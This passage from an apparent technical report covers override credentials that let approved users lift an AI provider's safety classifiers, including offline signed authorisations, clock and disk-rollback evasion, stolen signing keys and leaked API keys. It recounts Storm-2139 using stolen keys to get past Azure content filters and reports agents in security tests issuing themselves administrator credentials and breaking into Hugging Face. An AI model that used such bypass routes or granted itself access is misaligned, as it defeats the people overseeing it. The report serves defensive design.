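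The easiest improvement is to use letters as well as digits. An alphabet of 32 letters and digits, excluding easily confused ones such as O and 0, carries five bits per character. Sixteen of these characters are no more work to type than a bank card number, and they move the code from the second row of the table to the third. All 128 bits fit into 26 characters, which is tolerable for a code that a person types once. If a program enters the code, using all 128 bits adds no work for the user.

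The same arithmetic applies to derived codes. If the company cuts its HMAC output to eight digits, an attacker who copies the hash of one code can find that code in a tenth of a second, however strong the master key is. The other codes remain safe.

### What the UK requires of product passwords

UK regulations already distinguish between keyed and unkeyed derivation for passwords on consumer products that connect to a network. *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023) requires each product's password to be unique to that product or set by the user. A maker that issues unique passwords can't number them in sequence or base them on public information. It also can't derive them from serial numbers or similar identifiers, unless it uses encryption or a keyed hash that good industry practice accepts.

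Under the regulations, a hash is keyed only if nobody can reproduce its output without a secret key. Router makers that computed passwords from a serial number by a fixed procedure would therefore break the rule. HMAC with a well-guarded master key would satisfy it.

A random password avoids two possible disputes over the wording of the regulations. First, the ban on using public information has no exception for keyed hashes. A router's MAC address is public, so on a strict reading a maker couldn't derive a password from it, even with an excellent key. Second, a maker might claim that a constant hidden in every router's firmware is a secret key, because the definition depends on who is meant to know the key. That claim should fail, because the regulations judge good industry practice by what a skilled and experienced cryptographer would do.

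A maker can also comply by meeting two provisions of a European standard, ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2020). The first again requires passwords that are unique or set by the user. The second requires a maker that installs unique passwords to generate them in a way that reduces the risk of automated attacks on a whole class of device. ETSI gives "sufficiently randomized" passwords as an example, and warns against passwords related "in an obvious way" to public information such as a MAC address.

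A plain hash of the MAC address would fail the second provision, because a calculator that turns MAC addresses into passwords would automate attacks on a class of device.

ETSI also wants devices to make guessing over a network impractical, for instance with growing delays between attempts, though it exempts devices with very limited hardware. Its standard doesn't focus on attackers with prolonged physical access to a device, so a product can meet the standard and still be vulnerable to an owner who copies a hash and tests guesses offline.

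None of this governs access to AI models. The UK regulations cover consumer connectable products, and their definition of a password excludes API keys and cryptographic keys. A designer of override credentials can still use the rule on serial numbers as a minimum, but it would be better to drop the rule's exception wherever a server checks the code.

### Withdrawals, lost records and insiders

Keyed derivation becomes less simple once the issuer has to withdraw a code. The formula keeps producing the same code, so the server needs a database of withdrawn codes or of each device's current counter, though a smaller one than random codes require.

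Derived codes also fail more dangerously than random codes when a server loses its data. A server that loses its central record of random codes will reject every code, but one that loses its list of withdrawn codes and keeps checking derived codes by the formula alone will accept every withdrawn code again. A server that uses derived codes should therefore refuse them all when it can't read the list.

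With either derived or random codes, the issuer can't remotely withdraw a code from an instrument that never connects to anything. Someone has to visit the instrument or persuade its owner to enter a new setting. Signed authorisations with an end date work better here, if the user can load a file instead of typing a short code.

Insiders threaten both methods. With derived codes, an employee who copies the master key can keep making codes for years after leaving, and nothing distinguishes those codes from genuine ones. Hardware modules that compute codes without releasing the key make copying much harder, but an employee can still use the module to make codes while they have access. With random codes, an employee with access to the central record can copy it or add a false entry. The issuer can look for false entries by comparing the record with its list of approvals, provided that the same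 employee can't edit both.

| What happens | One master key | Separate batch keys | Random codes in a central record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code leaks | The thief gets that holder's access only | The same | The same |
| The central secret leaks | The thief can compute every code | The thief can compute one batch's codes, if the issuer keeps the keys apart | The thief gets every code that the record holds in recoverable form, or none if it holds only hashes of long codes |
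| The issuer loses its database | It can recompute codes, but withdrawn ones may work again | The same | Server-checked codes stop working, and the issuer can't look up codes for offline devices |
| Devices work offline | Possible, if each device holds only its own key | The same | Possible, if the factory writes a code or its hash into each device |
| The issuer withdraws one code | It needs a list of withdrawn codes or current counters | The same | It deletes one entry, but offline devices don't notice |
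| An insider turns dishonest | They can copy one short key and make codes unseen | They can do this for the batches whose keys they can reach | They can copy the record or add entries, which an audit may catch |

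## Authorising devices that cannot ask a server

Some AI models run on devices that cannot reach a server to check a login, such as a mining robot, a vehicle beyond mobile coverage, or a computer on a power company network kept off the internet. The provider can still lift a safeguard on these devices by issuing a signed authorisation, a short statement of what the user may do. The device checks the signature with the provider's public key.

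Every device can hold the same public key because, as the IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) states, anyone can freely publish a public key. An owner who takes the device apart therefore learns nothing that would help to forge an authorisation. RFC 9200, a 2022 IETF standard for controlling access to small devices, warns that if devices shared a secret key instead, any of them could alter an authorisation without the others noticing.

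The device's owner must not be able to replace the public key with their own, because they could then sign their own authorisations. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes licences that AI chips would need in order to run, and puts the public key in the chip's firmware. The manufacturer signs the firmware, so changing the key invalidates the signature.

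### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a power company runs a model on a server in its closed control network. Its security team wants to test the network, but the cyber classifier blocks the work. The provider has already approved the company, so the exchange could go like this:

1. The server writes a request file with its device ID, a hash of the model's weights, and a challenge of 32 random bytes. It keeps a copy of the challenge.
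2. A tester carries the file to a computer with an internet connection, logs in to the company's approved account, and uploads the file along with the public key of her security key.
3. The provider checks the company's entitlement, adds the safeguard to be lifted and a time limit, signs everything, and keeps a record.
4. The tester carries the signed file back to the server.
5. The server checks the signature and compares the device ID, model hash and challenge with its own. It then has the tester's security key sign a second challenge, much as a website does at login.
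6. The server deletes the first challenge, writes a log entry and turns off the cyber classifier. When the time limit runs out, it turns the classifier back on.

If any check fails, the classifier stays on. If they all pass, the server deletes the challenge before turning off the classifier, so that no one can cut the power between the two steps and use the same file again.

The signed file might contain these fields:

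| Field | Example | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Safeguard authorisation, format 1 | Passing off another signed file, such as a software update, as an authorisation |
| Device | Server 0417 | Copying the file to another device |
| Model | A hash that begins 9c41e7 | Using the file on a later model |
| Challenge | 32 bytes that begin 5be20d | Replaying the file after its time limit |
| Safeguard | Cyber classifier only | Widening the scope, for instance to biology |
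| Holder | The public key of the tester's security key | Use by someone who finds or steals the file |
| Limit | 80 hours of use, and no later than 14 March 2027 | Keeping the safeguard off indefinitely |
| Signature | 64 bytes, computed over all the other fields | Changing a field or inventing a new file |

The model field is somewhat inconvenient for the customer, because every update to the weights requires a new authorisation. But a provider willing to lift a safeguard on one model may not want to lift it on a much more capable successor.

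### How Arm unlocks chips for debugging

Chip designers already have a specification for a similar exchange. Engineers can use a chip's debug port to read its memory and control its software, so makers restrict the port before they sell the product. Arm's *Authenticated Debug Access Control* (2022) specifies how an approved engineer can unlock it. The chip issues a random 256-bit challenge, and the engineer's computer answers with a token whose signature is

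signature = Sign(private key, header ‖ hash of extensions ‖ challenge)

The header lists the permissions the engineer wants, and the extensions hold optional details. The chip checks the signature against its own copy of the challenge, so it rejects any token recorded in an earlier session.

The engineer's key gets its authority from a chain of certificates, which are signed statements about who holds which key and what they may unlock. For example, a manufacturer can sign a certificate for its repair department, which then signs one for a technician. The manufacturer can keep its own key offline and rarely use it. Each certificate can limit access to one device or one product family, and can also limit the permissions:

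granted = requested AND limit of certificate 1 AND limit of certificate 2 ...

Suppose the department's certificate permits reading logs and pausing the processor, and the technician asks to pause the processor and read secure memory. The chip grants only the pause, because the technician's certificate can't add a permission that the department lacks. An AI provider could use the same method to let a regional office lift cyber safeguards but not biological ones.

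Two of Arm's choices would be risky in an override scheme. First, a certificate with an all-zero device ID works on any device, so an employee who forgets to fill in the field authorises the whole product line. An AI provider should make devices reject all-zero IDs. Second, Arm's standard certificate fields don't include an expiry date. Restarting the chip from a full power-off should lock it again, but an engineer whose certificate still works can then unlock it. Makers can add their own fields, and an override scheme would need one for expiry.

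According to Trusted Firmware-M's *ADAC implementation for RSE platform*, the platform, which is built on Arm's specification, should change the signed report on its own state when someone turns on debugging in its most protected part. An AI device could likewise change its signed report when a safeguard is off, so that other systems relying on the model could detect the change.

### Why nobody can type a signature

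Ed25519, a widely used signature method, produces the 64-byte signature in the example. Written in the 32-character alphabet suggested earlier for typed codes, the signature is 103 characters long. A patient person could type it, but would probably make mistakes. The 32-byte challenge, which has to be sent in the other direction, adds another 52 characters.

A large enough quantum computer could work out an Ed25519 private key from the public one. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* specifies ML-DSA, a signature method that cryptographers believe would withstand such a computer. But its signatures are much longer than Ed25519's. Open Quantum Safe's *ML-DSA* lists 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA-44, or 3,872 typed characters, which would take more than an hour to enter at one character a second. The public key also grows from 32 bytes to 1,312, but a device that can store an AI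 model can easily store that.

The issuer can shorten an HMAC code but not a signature. A device that holds the HMAC key computes the whole code itself and checks however many characters the issuer sent against it. A device with only a public key can't compute the signature, so it needs the full signature to verify it.

Signed authorisations have to be delivered as files or as images that a camera can read. The largest standard QR code holds 2,953 bytes, just enough for an ML-DSA-44 signature and about 500 bytes of other fields. If someone must read the authorisation out over the phone, a short HMAC code made with a key unique to the device is better.

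Devices that stay in service for 15 years need either ML-DSA from the start or a safe way to change signature methods later. Arm recommends supporting more than one method and says firmware updates must be able to replace both broken code and the keys that devices trust.

### Clocks that the owner can set back

An owner who controls the clock can evade an expiry date. If the power company set its server's clock back to 1 March every morning, an authorisation that ends on 14 March would never expire. The server can store the latest date its clock has shown and reject earlier ones, but the owner may be able to stop the clock instead. Also, if someone accidentally set the clock to 2035, every authorisation would end at once.

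Counting use avoids most of these problems. Each of Petrie's chip licences allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that drive a processor. One example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or nearly six days at two billion cycles a second. Before starting work, the chip checks that the licence names this device, has a higher number than any used before, grants a reasonable allowance, and carries a valid signature. The chip then records the licence as used and counts down the cycles. At zero it stops until it gets another licence.

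In Petrie's basic design, switching the chip off forfeits the rest of the allowance. This is inconvenient for honest users, but saving the unused allowance would require memory that the owner can't rewrite. An owner might also interfere with the counter, so Petrie suggests comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree.

The IETF has a related method for devices without reliable clocks, which counts an authorisation's lifetime from when the device first receives it. The IETF acknowledges that a user can make an authorisation last longer by delaying its delivery to the device, and that a device may lose its count in an unexpected restart. Saving the count regularly helps with restarts, but the IETF sees no way to prevent delayed delivery unless the device sometimes goes online.

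A challenge narrows that gap. The server could discard its challenge after 72 hours of running time without an answer. The owner could stop this countdown by switching the server off, but couldn't use the model while it was off. The 80-hour limit in the example would cap total use even if the owner set the clock back every day.

### What has become of chip licences

Licences like Petrie's are meant to make stolen or smuggled AI chips useless. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version in which a chip without a current licence may slow down instead of stopping. Petrie estimated that manufacturers could add licensing to some existing chips within a year through a firmware update.

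So far, US lawmakers have focused on locating chips. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It wouldn't let anyone switch off a diverted chip (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026). Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence.

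CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia will also require some overseas data centres to use a tool that verifies where their chips are. Offline licensing provides a detailed design to learn from, but there is no record yet of how well it withstands owners determined to bypass it.

### Withdrawing access without a connection

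RFC 9200 does not specify how to cancel an authorisation on a device that never connects, because the framework it builds on assumes authorisations are short-lived. The IETF acknowledges that this assumption may not hold for disconnected devices and that such devices would need further standards.

The practical way to end access on a device that cannot ask a server is to issue short authorisations and refuse to renew them. If a provider withdraws approval at a random moment during a 30-day authorisation, the customer keeps access for another 15 days on average. With seven-day authorisations, the average falls to three and a half days, but someone has to carry files back and forth 52 times a year instead of about 12.

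Users could defeat short limits by collecting authorisations in advance. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. A simpler defence is for the device to keep only one challenge open at a time. It will then accept only one answer, so users cannot stockpile authorisations.

A new authorisation can also carry a list of the ones the issuer has withdrawn. If a tester leaves the power company, the file her replacement brings can list her authorisation as withdrawn. The withdrawal takes effect only if the server receives that file, so an owner can keep the old access by not loading it.

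Sequence numbers save the device from storing a long list, but they can cancel authorisations too early. Under the IETF's method, a device stores the highest number among its expired authorisations and treats all lower numbers as expired. If number 12 lasts a month and number 13 lasts a day, number 12 stops working as soon as number 13 expires. The issuer can prevent this by giving all authorisations for a device the same lifetime.

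### Restored disks and old software

An owner can copy the server's disk while the challenge is open, use the authorisation, and then restore the copy. This brings back the deleted challenge and the unused 80 hours, so the same file works again. Signing the server's records doesn't prevent this because the old records also have valid signatures.

The device needs memory that the owner can't reset to an earlier state. Petrie suggests a counter made of tiny fuses that the chip burns one by one and can't restore. Space is limited, perhaps to tens or hundreds of bits. If a chip has 100 spare fuses and burns one for each licence, weekly licences would use them up in less than two years, and monthly ones in about eight.

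A device without such memory can create a new challenge each time it starts and keep it only in working memory. Restoring an old copy of the disk then can't bring back an earlier challenge, but the owner needs a new credential from the issuer after every restart.

Owners can also reinstall an older version of the software, from before the maker added the check or fixed a flaw in it, because the old version still has the maker's valid signature. To prevent this, a second counter can record the lowest version the device may run. Each security update has to raise that minimum, because a faulty release stays usable on a device until the minimum is above it.

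### What secure boot and trusted execution add

A signature can't stop the owner from deleting the code that checks it.

Secure boot makes this harder. When the device starts, code that the factory fixed in the chip checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the next, and so on. For an AI device, the chain has to include the model's weights, the classifiers and the program that checks authorisations. If it ends at the operating system, the owner can remove the authorisation check or load weights retrained to stop refusing. Petrie infers from Nvidia's public documentation that its H100 chip has secure boot and protection against old firmware.

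Secure boot controls which software starts, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from exploiting a flaw in approved software once it is running. It also doesn't keep the weights secret, so an owner could take out the disk, copy the weights and run them on another computer with no checks.

A trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose memory even the operating system can't read, can guard against copying of the weights. The maker can encrypt the weights on the disk and have the device release the decryption key only inside this environment, after confirming that the approved software is running there. The model and the authorisation check both have to run inside it, because if only the check does, the owner can ignore its result.

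Physical attacks are still possible. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected processors by tapping the wires to the memory, disturbing the power supply or measuring tiny differences in power use. Arm's specification does not cover the security of the chip itself, and the IETF calls the extraction of keys from devices a real risk.

Petrie argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. That difficulty helps export controls, because a smuggler has to break into each chip separately. But someone who extracts a model's weights from one device can copy them to any number of computers. When deciding which models to put on offline devices, an AI provider therefore has to assume that a well-equipped owner needs to succeed only once.

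### When someone steals the signing key

All these precautions work only if nobody but the issuer can sign credentials. In 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group associated with the Chinese government, used a stolen Microsoft key to sign its own login tokens, and Microsoft's email service accepted them as genuine.

Microsoft (2023) found that the group had entered email accounts at about 25 organisations, starting on 15 May. It began investigating on 16 June, after a customer reported unusual activity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 MEO Intrusion* (2024) that the victims included many of the senior US officials who managed relations with China. The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have happened".

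The key dated from 2016 and was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens let it work for business accounts too. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) reported the board's finding that the key and the flaw together opened "essentially any Exchange Online account". Microsoft first said that the group had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when it fails. It corrected that explanation in March 2024 and hadn't established how the theft happened, according to ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*.

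A thief with an AI provider's signing key could likewise lift any safeguard on any device that trusts that key. The fields in the power company's file wouldn't prevent this, because the thief could fill in the right device, model and challenge and list their own security key as the holder's. Microsoft could block the forged tokens on its own servers, but offline devices would keep accepting forged files until someone visited each device and replaced the public key.

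Providers can limit the damage from a stolen key by using separate keys for separate safeguards and product lines, and by having devices check that each key is used only for its own purpose. Petrie also suggests requiring signatures from several organisations, such as two out of three, so that one stolen key isn't enough to sign a valid credential. A provider could also store a second public key in each device, lock the matching private key in a safe, and use it only to replace the first key.

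Maintenance staff can also detect forgeries by comparing each device's log with the provider's record of every authorisation it signed. An authorisation that appears only in the device's log is a sign that someone else has the key.

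## Storing, limiting and withdrawing credentials

Even an override credential that nobody can guess may end up with the wrong person. Staff may copy it into a script, an employee may issue one to a friend, or a tester may leave without anyone cancelling theirs. The issuer needs a daily routine to prevent these failures, starting with how it handles its master and signing keys.

### Keys that stay in their module

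A hardware security module stores keys and computes with them but doesn't release them. When a customer is approved, the provider's issuing software sends the module the text of the authorisation, and the module returns a signature. The module generates the signing key itself, so employees never have a file they could copy. Cloud companies rent out such modules, so a small provider doesn't have to buy one.

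The module signs improper requests as well as proper ones, so an intruder who controls the issuing software can keep obtaining signatures for as long as the intrusion lasts. The provider should cap the number of signatures per day and send a log of them to a machine that the issuing software can't alter. If the provider normally issues 20 authorisations a day, a cap of 50 will rarely block legitimate requests, but an intruder who tries to sign thousands overnight will reach it and set off an alarm.

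Modules also break, so the key needs a backup, and a complete backup in one safe is one more thing to steal. The provider can split the key among three managers so that any two can restore it. A computer picks a random number a and gives manager x the share

share(x) = K + a·x mod p

where K is the key and p is a prime number larger than any possible key. With K = 5, a = 3 and p = 11, the shares are 8, 0 and 3. The first two managers can subtract their shares to find a, which is 0 − 8 = 3 (mod 11), and then K = 8 − 3 = 5. A single manager learns nothing, because one share fits every possible key equally well. They should combine the shares inside a new module, since an ordinary laptop would then hold the whole key.

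### Requiring two people to issue

If the same employee decides that an applicant qualifies and also creates the credential, an attacker needs to bribe or trick only one person. A provider can divide the work like this:

1. A reviewer checks the application and signs a request that names the account, the safeguard and the end date.
2. A second employee, who has no power to approve applications, checks the request and signs the same text.
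3. The issuing software confirms that the signatures come from two different people with the right roles, and only then calls the module.

Both employees have to sign the full text. If they only click "approve" on a ticket, someone can change the end date afterwards. Adding a name to the list of reviewers should also take two people, or an administrator could add a person who doesn't exist.

Suppose ten employees can issue credentials, and each has a 1% chance per year of turning dishonest or losing control of their login. If any of them can issue a credential alone, the chance that at least one fails in this way is 9.6% a year. If two must approve each credential, the relevant risk is that at least two fail in the same year, which has a 0.4% chance. The 0.4% figure assumes that the failures are unrelated, but one phishing campaign can catch both approvers. A second approver who signs everything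 also adds no protection.

One person should be able to withdraw a credential. Waiting for a second person's approval gives a thief more time to use it, while a mistaken withdrawal inconveniences a customer until someone reverses it.

### Hashes and recognisable prefixes

A server that stores only the hash of each code should show a new code to the customer once and then discard it. Support staff then can't look up a code, so a customer who loses one has to get a new one, but a caller also can't trick staff into revealing one.

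The code should begin with a few fixed, unusual characters so that automated scanners can find leaked copies. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched ten million popular websites for exposed API keys and tested the results with harmless requests to each provider. Their pattern for GitHub keys also matched tracking numbers and other strings that were not keys, and only 119 of its 1.9 million candidates worked. For Telegram, whose keys have a fixed structure, 186 of 219 candidates worked. A prefix also helps a thief recognise the code, but a thief who finds it next to a provider's name probably knows what it is anyway.

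### Where copies end up

There are no good figures on leaked override credentials, but there are some on leaked ordinary API keys for AI services. Those figures are relevant because programs in OpenAI's Daybreak use an API key from an enabled project.

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, scans new public code on GitHub for known key formats and filters out likely false alarms. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. The company reprocessed its data back to 2021 to make the years comparable, but it also added many detectors for AI services in 2025, so better detection may account for part of the rise. Many leaked keys also no longer work. Of the 24,008 secrets GitGuardian found in files that connect AI models to outside tools, it confirmed that 2,117 were live.

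Demir and colleagues, who counted only working keys, found 181 OpenAI keys on 256 websites in a September 2025 crawl. Of all the exposures they found in JavaScript, the code that runs in a visitor's browser, 62% were in bundles that build tools had assembled from many files. A company that scans only its source code can miss these, so it should scan the finished website as well.

Keys also leak through messages and tickets. According to GitGuardian, 28% of incidents began entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. It rated 57% of those critical, compared with 44% of incidents found only in code. People often paste keys into these tools during urgent troubleshooting, which is also when a security team is likely to be using an override. The support desk should tell customers never to send a credential, and should revoke any that arrives in a ticket.

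Even people who work in security can expose credentials by mistake. In May 2026, Krebs on Security reported that a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had exposed credentials for highly privileged government cloud accounts in a public GitHub repository.

A credential in a prompt ends up in logs, just as a secret phrase trained into a model does. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe how a key pasted into a chat can also spread to the model's stored memory, generated code and error messages. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a key can enter the model's context without the user pasting it, because the model may read the output of a program that prints the key, and that existing leak detectors don't cover this route.

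### Storm-2139

Criminals have already used stolen keys to get past an AI provider's safeguards. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images through the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group stole keys from several customers, built software that let less skilled people use them and get around the content filters, and produced thousands of harmful images.

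Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Bass (2025), in *Microsoft Outs Hackers Behind Tools to Bypass Generative AI Guardrails*, reported that it sold other malicious groups access and instructions for creating harmful content, including nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities. According to one tip sent to Microsoft's lawyers, a single relay service had more than 3,500 users, but nobody has confirmed that figure.

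In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a US federal court. The lawsuit allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* announced in February 2025 that the company had identified four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and was preparing criminal referrals. These are Microsoft's claims and not a court's findings.

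It isn't certain how all the keys got out. Microsoft says in its announcement that the group scraped them from public sources, and ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* gave the same explanation when reporting on the original lawsuit. But in the amended complaint, Microsoft says that the precise method used to obtain all the keys is unknown, and that at least one defendant had been active on a website that trades in breached data.

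Each key had 52 random letters and digits, or well over 250 bits of entropy, so nobody could have guessed one. Microsoft advises customers to use its identity service instead of keys for production work, or to monitor who has the keys and replace them regularly. But most Azure services use keys by default, so customers get the weaker option unless they change the setting.

Azure also lets approved customers fully control the content filters. Someone who stole one of their keys might not need to get around the filters. Providers should require a stronger login before granting that kind of exemption.

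### Limiting what a thief can do

A credential should lift one safeguard on one model for one project, so that someone who steals a malware team's key can't use it for biology. The server should count successful requests as well as wrong guesses. If a team normally sends 300 requests a day, a daily limit of 1,000 allows for busy days but makes the key of little use to a reseller with thousands of customers.

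If a provider accepts requests only from registered network addresses, as OpenAI does by default for GPT-6 Cyber, a copied key won't work from any other address. Storm-2139 sent its customers' requests through its own relay, so such a rule would presumably have blocked many of them.

A provider can also bind a token to a private key held by the customer's program by writing a hash of the matching public key into the token. For each request, the program signs the content, the time and a new random number. The server checks the signature against the public key whose hash is in the token and rejects any random number it has seen before. Someone who copies the token from a log can't sign new requests, and an old signature isn't valid for them. The private key has to be stored somewhere safer than the file that holds the token, or a thief can take both.

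Expiry dates limit the damage when nobody notices a theft. As with offline authorisations, a credential stolen at a random moment has half its life left on average. That gives the thief 3.5 days from a seven-day key, such as those Anthropic still accepts in its lowest tier, and 30 minutes from a one-hour token. If the credential lasts for a time L and the issuer revokes it a time D after the theft, with D shorter than L, the average falls to D − D²/2L:

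| Lifetime | Nobody notices | Revoked after 30 days | Revoked after 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Seven days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 1.7 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 25 days | 2 days |
| No expiry | No limit | 30 days | 2 days |

An issuer that reliably notices theft within two days gains little by cutting a key's life from 90 days to seven, but few organisations are that quick. The exposures that Demir and colleagues found had lasted 12 months on average. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and over 64% still worked in January 2026. A seven-day key exposed on a web page for a year would work for only about 2% of that time.

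The averages understate the risk if a thief steals credentials as soon as the issuer creates them, for example by reading a log that records each new token. A thief who controls the customer's machine can also collect every replacement. Withdrawing a customer's entitlement doesn't stop a token already in use unless the server checks the entitlement on each request. If the server checks only when it issues tokens, a dismissed tester with a one-hour token may keep access for up to an hour.

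### Keeping credentials away from AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can act on its own, for instance by running commands and reading files. On a tester's laptop, it can often read whatever the tester can, including a token in a settings file. If that token lifts the agent's safeguards, the agent could use it to lift them itself.

OpenAI reported that during security tests in July 2026, agents found stored signing-key material and used it to issue themselves an administrator credential. That credential controlled an internal software service, not the model's safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour in these incidents to their attempts to complete the tests. An agent with access to an override credential could similarly use it to complete a task that a safeguard had blocked.

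The restricted model must be unable to read its override or request one. The server should choose the safeguards from the account's entitlement before the model starts, and nothing the model writes should change that choice. The agent also needs its own account, with no access to the application form, the approval page or the issuing software. When a person approves an override by touching a hardware key, a separate screen should show what they are approving, because an agent that controls the laptop could display something else on the laptop's own screen.

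Some agents need credentials for other services, and the software around the model can supply these without revealing them to the agent. The agent names a connection, such as "GitHub", and a separate program adds the key to the request after it has left the agent's environment. Kenney and colleagues ran 16 checks on one such product, made by their own company. The agent's code could make an authenticated request to GitHub, but the researchers didn't find the key in its settings, in the file locations they checked or in requests to unrelated services.

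Sixteen checks by the manufacturer are weak evidence of security, and they didn't cover redirected requests or a hostile destination. Kenney and colleagues also acknowledge that hiding a key does little about excessive permissions. Their risk score for an over-privileged connection fell only from 20 to 15, on a scale where 25 is the worst. An agent that can name a connection to an unrestricted model can get unrestricted answers without seeing the key. The agent's list of permitted connections therefore has to exclude that connection, and a program outside the model has to enforce the list.

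### Emergency access

Users of OpenAI's recovery key must wait 48 hours, which is too long for an approved team that loses access while its network is under attack. A provider can prepare for an outage by creating a few emergency credentials and locking them away.

An emergency credential could let two duty managers restore cyber access, for at most 24 hours, to customers on a list the provider printed the previous week. It shouldn't add new customers or lift other safeguards. The provider can keep each credential on a hardware key in a numbered, sealed bag, with the same setup in two buildings. The servers need a small separate program to check the credential, since the main record may have failed.

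Any use of the emergency program should immediately alert the head of security and someone outside the team, by a route that doesn't depend on the main system. If nobody planned the use, they should treat it as a theft. The program should also not run if it can't record what it does. Otherwise, an attacker could cause an outage to get unlogged access.

Emergency credentials can become unusable without anyone noticing. A certificate expires, a software update ends support for an old format, or the two people who know the safe's combination leave the company. Every three months, staff should open one bag, use the credential on a test account, confirm that the alarm reaches the right people, and seal a replacement.

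### What to do after a suspected leak

The people on duty should practise these steps before they need them:

1. Revoke the credential, along with any sessions and tokens that came from it. If the approved user may be responsible, suspend the entitlement too.
2. Confirm that the safeguards are back on. Try the old credential, which should fail, then send a harmless test request that the classifiers always block.
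3. Find out what the thief did, from the earliest possible moment of exposure until the revocation. Look for new accounts and credentials as well as dangerous requests.
4. Check whether the master key or signing key was within the thief's reach. If it was, replace it before going on.
5. Fix the cause of the leak, verify the holder again and issue a new credential.

Staff shouldn't wait for proof before taking the first step. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which OpenAI's responders traced to a security test. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

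Deleting the exposed copy of a credential is no substitute for revoking it, because other copies may survive in an archive or a thief's notes. After Demir and colleagues notified the affected websites, exposures fell by half within 14 days, but the number of working keys fell by only about 26%. By day 172, exposures had risen again from 706 to 1,019, probably because websites had accidentally republished keys. The cause of an exposure therefore needs to be fixed before the customer gets a new credential.

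The second step detects servers that haven't received the revocation. If each server caches permissions for 15 minutes to save time, the thief can keep using the credential for that long. Staff should repeat the test on every route to the model, since a single overlooked interface could still give the thief access.

A provider may delete the records needed to investigate a stolen credential before it learns of the theft. Microsoft keeps prompts and answers from the Azure OpenAI Service for up to 30 days, and keeps none for customers approved to turn off abuse monitoring. A provider with the same policy that learned of a theft after two months would have little to examine. It can keep a smaller record for longer, with each request's time, account, network address, model and active safeguards, but not the customer's text.

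The search has to include anything the thief created. After the July incident, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had made. It also noted that agents that could generate new administrator credentials did not need to keep permanent access. Deleting accounts achieves little if an intruder still has the key used to create them, because the intruder can make more.

To replace a signing key, the provider generates a new one in a hardware security module, gives the servers the new public key and tells them to reject the old one. A stolen key keeps working until the servers reject it. With derived codes, the provider switches to a new master key and refuses codes with the old version number. Offline devices need a visit or a signed update to receive these changes.

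Every customer whose credential depended on the old key then needs a new credential. If a provider has 200 approved customers and each replacement takes two employees 20 minutes, one pair needs about 67 hours and five pairs need about 13. The provider should first serve customers who are currently under attack. Emergency credentials can cover some of the wait, but only if the provider signed them with a different key.

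## Testing a scheme before relying on it

A provider that finds a flaw after launch may have to replace every customer's credential, so it should have someone who isn't on the design team try to break the scheme before launch. The tester should first check whether an outsider can work out a valid code, because that flaw would affect every user at once.

### The prediction test

The company with 200,000 laboratory instruments could run the test like this:

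1. It sets up a copy of its issuing system with a new master key, so that the test can't endanger real customers.
2. It gives the tester the full design, the source code, and 10,000 device IDs with their valid codes and times of issue. It also supplies one instrument from the test system for the tester to take apart. It withholds only the master key and the other instruments' keys.
3. The tester may request codes for more device IDs of their own choice.
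4. The tester picks 100 other device IDs, excluding the opened instrument, and submits one code for each.

The scheme fails if any of the 100 codes works. With random eight-digit codes, the chance that any of 100 guesses is right is one in a million, so the company can't plausibly attribute a success to luck.

A code computed from a serial number by a fixed formula fails as soon as the tester reads the design. A scheme like Volkswagen's fails when the tester copies the shared key from an opened device. If the company seeded its random generator with the time of day, the tester can try each second around a recorded time of issue as the seed until one reproduces a known code, then compute the codes that followed.

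If the company withholds the design from the tester to make the test harder, it will learn only whether that tester can discover the procedure, which an attacker may already know.

### What counts as a forgery

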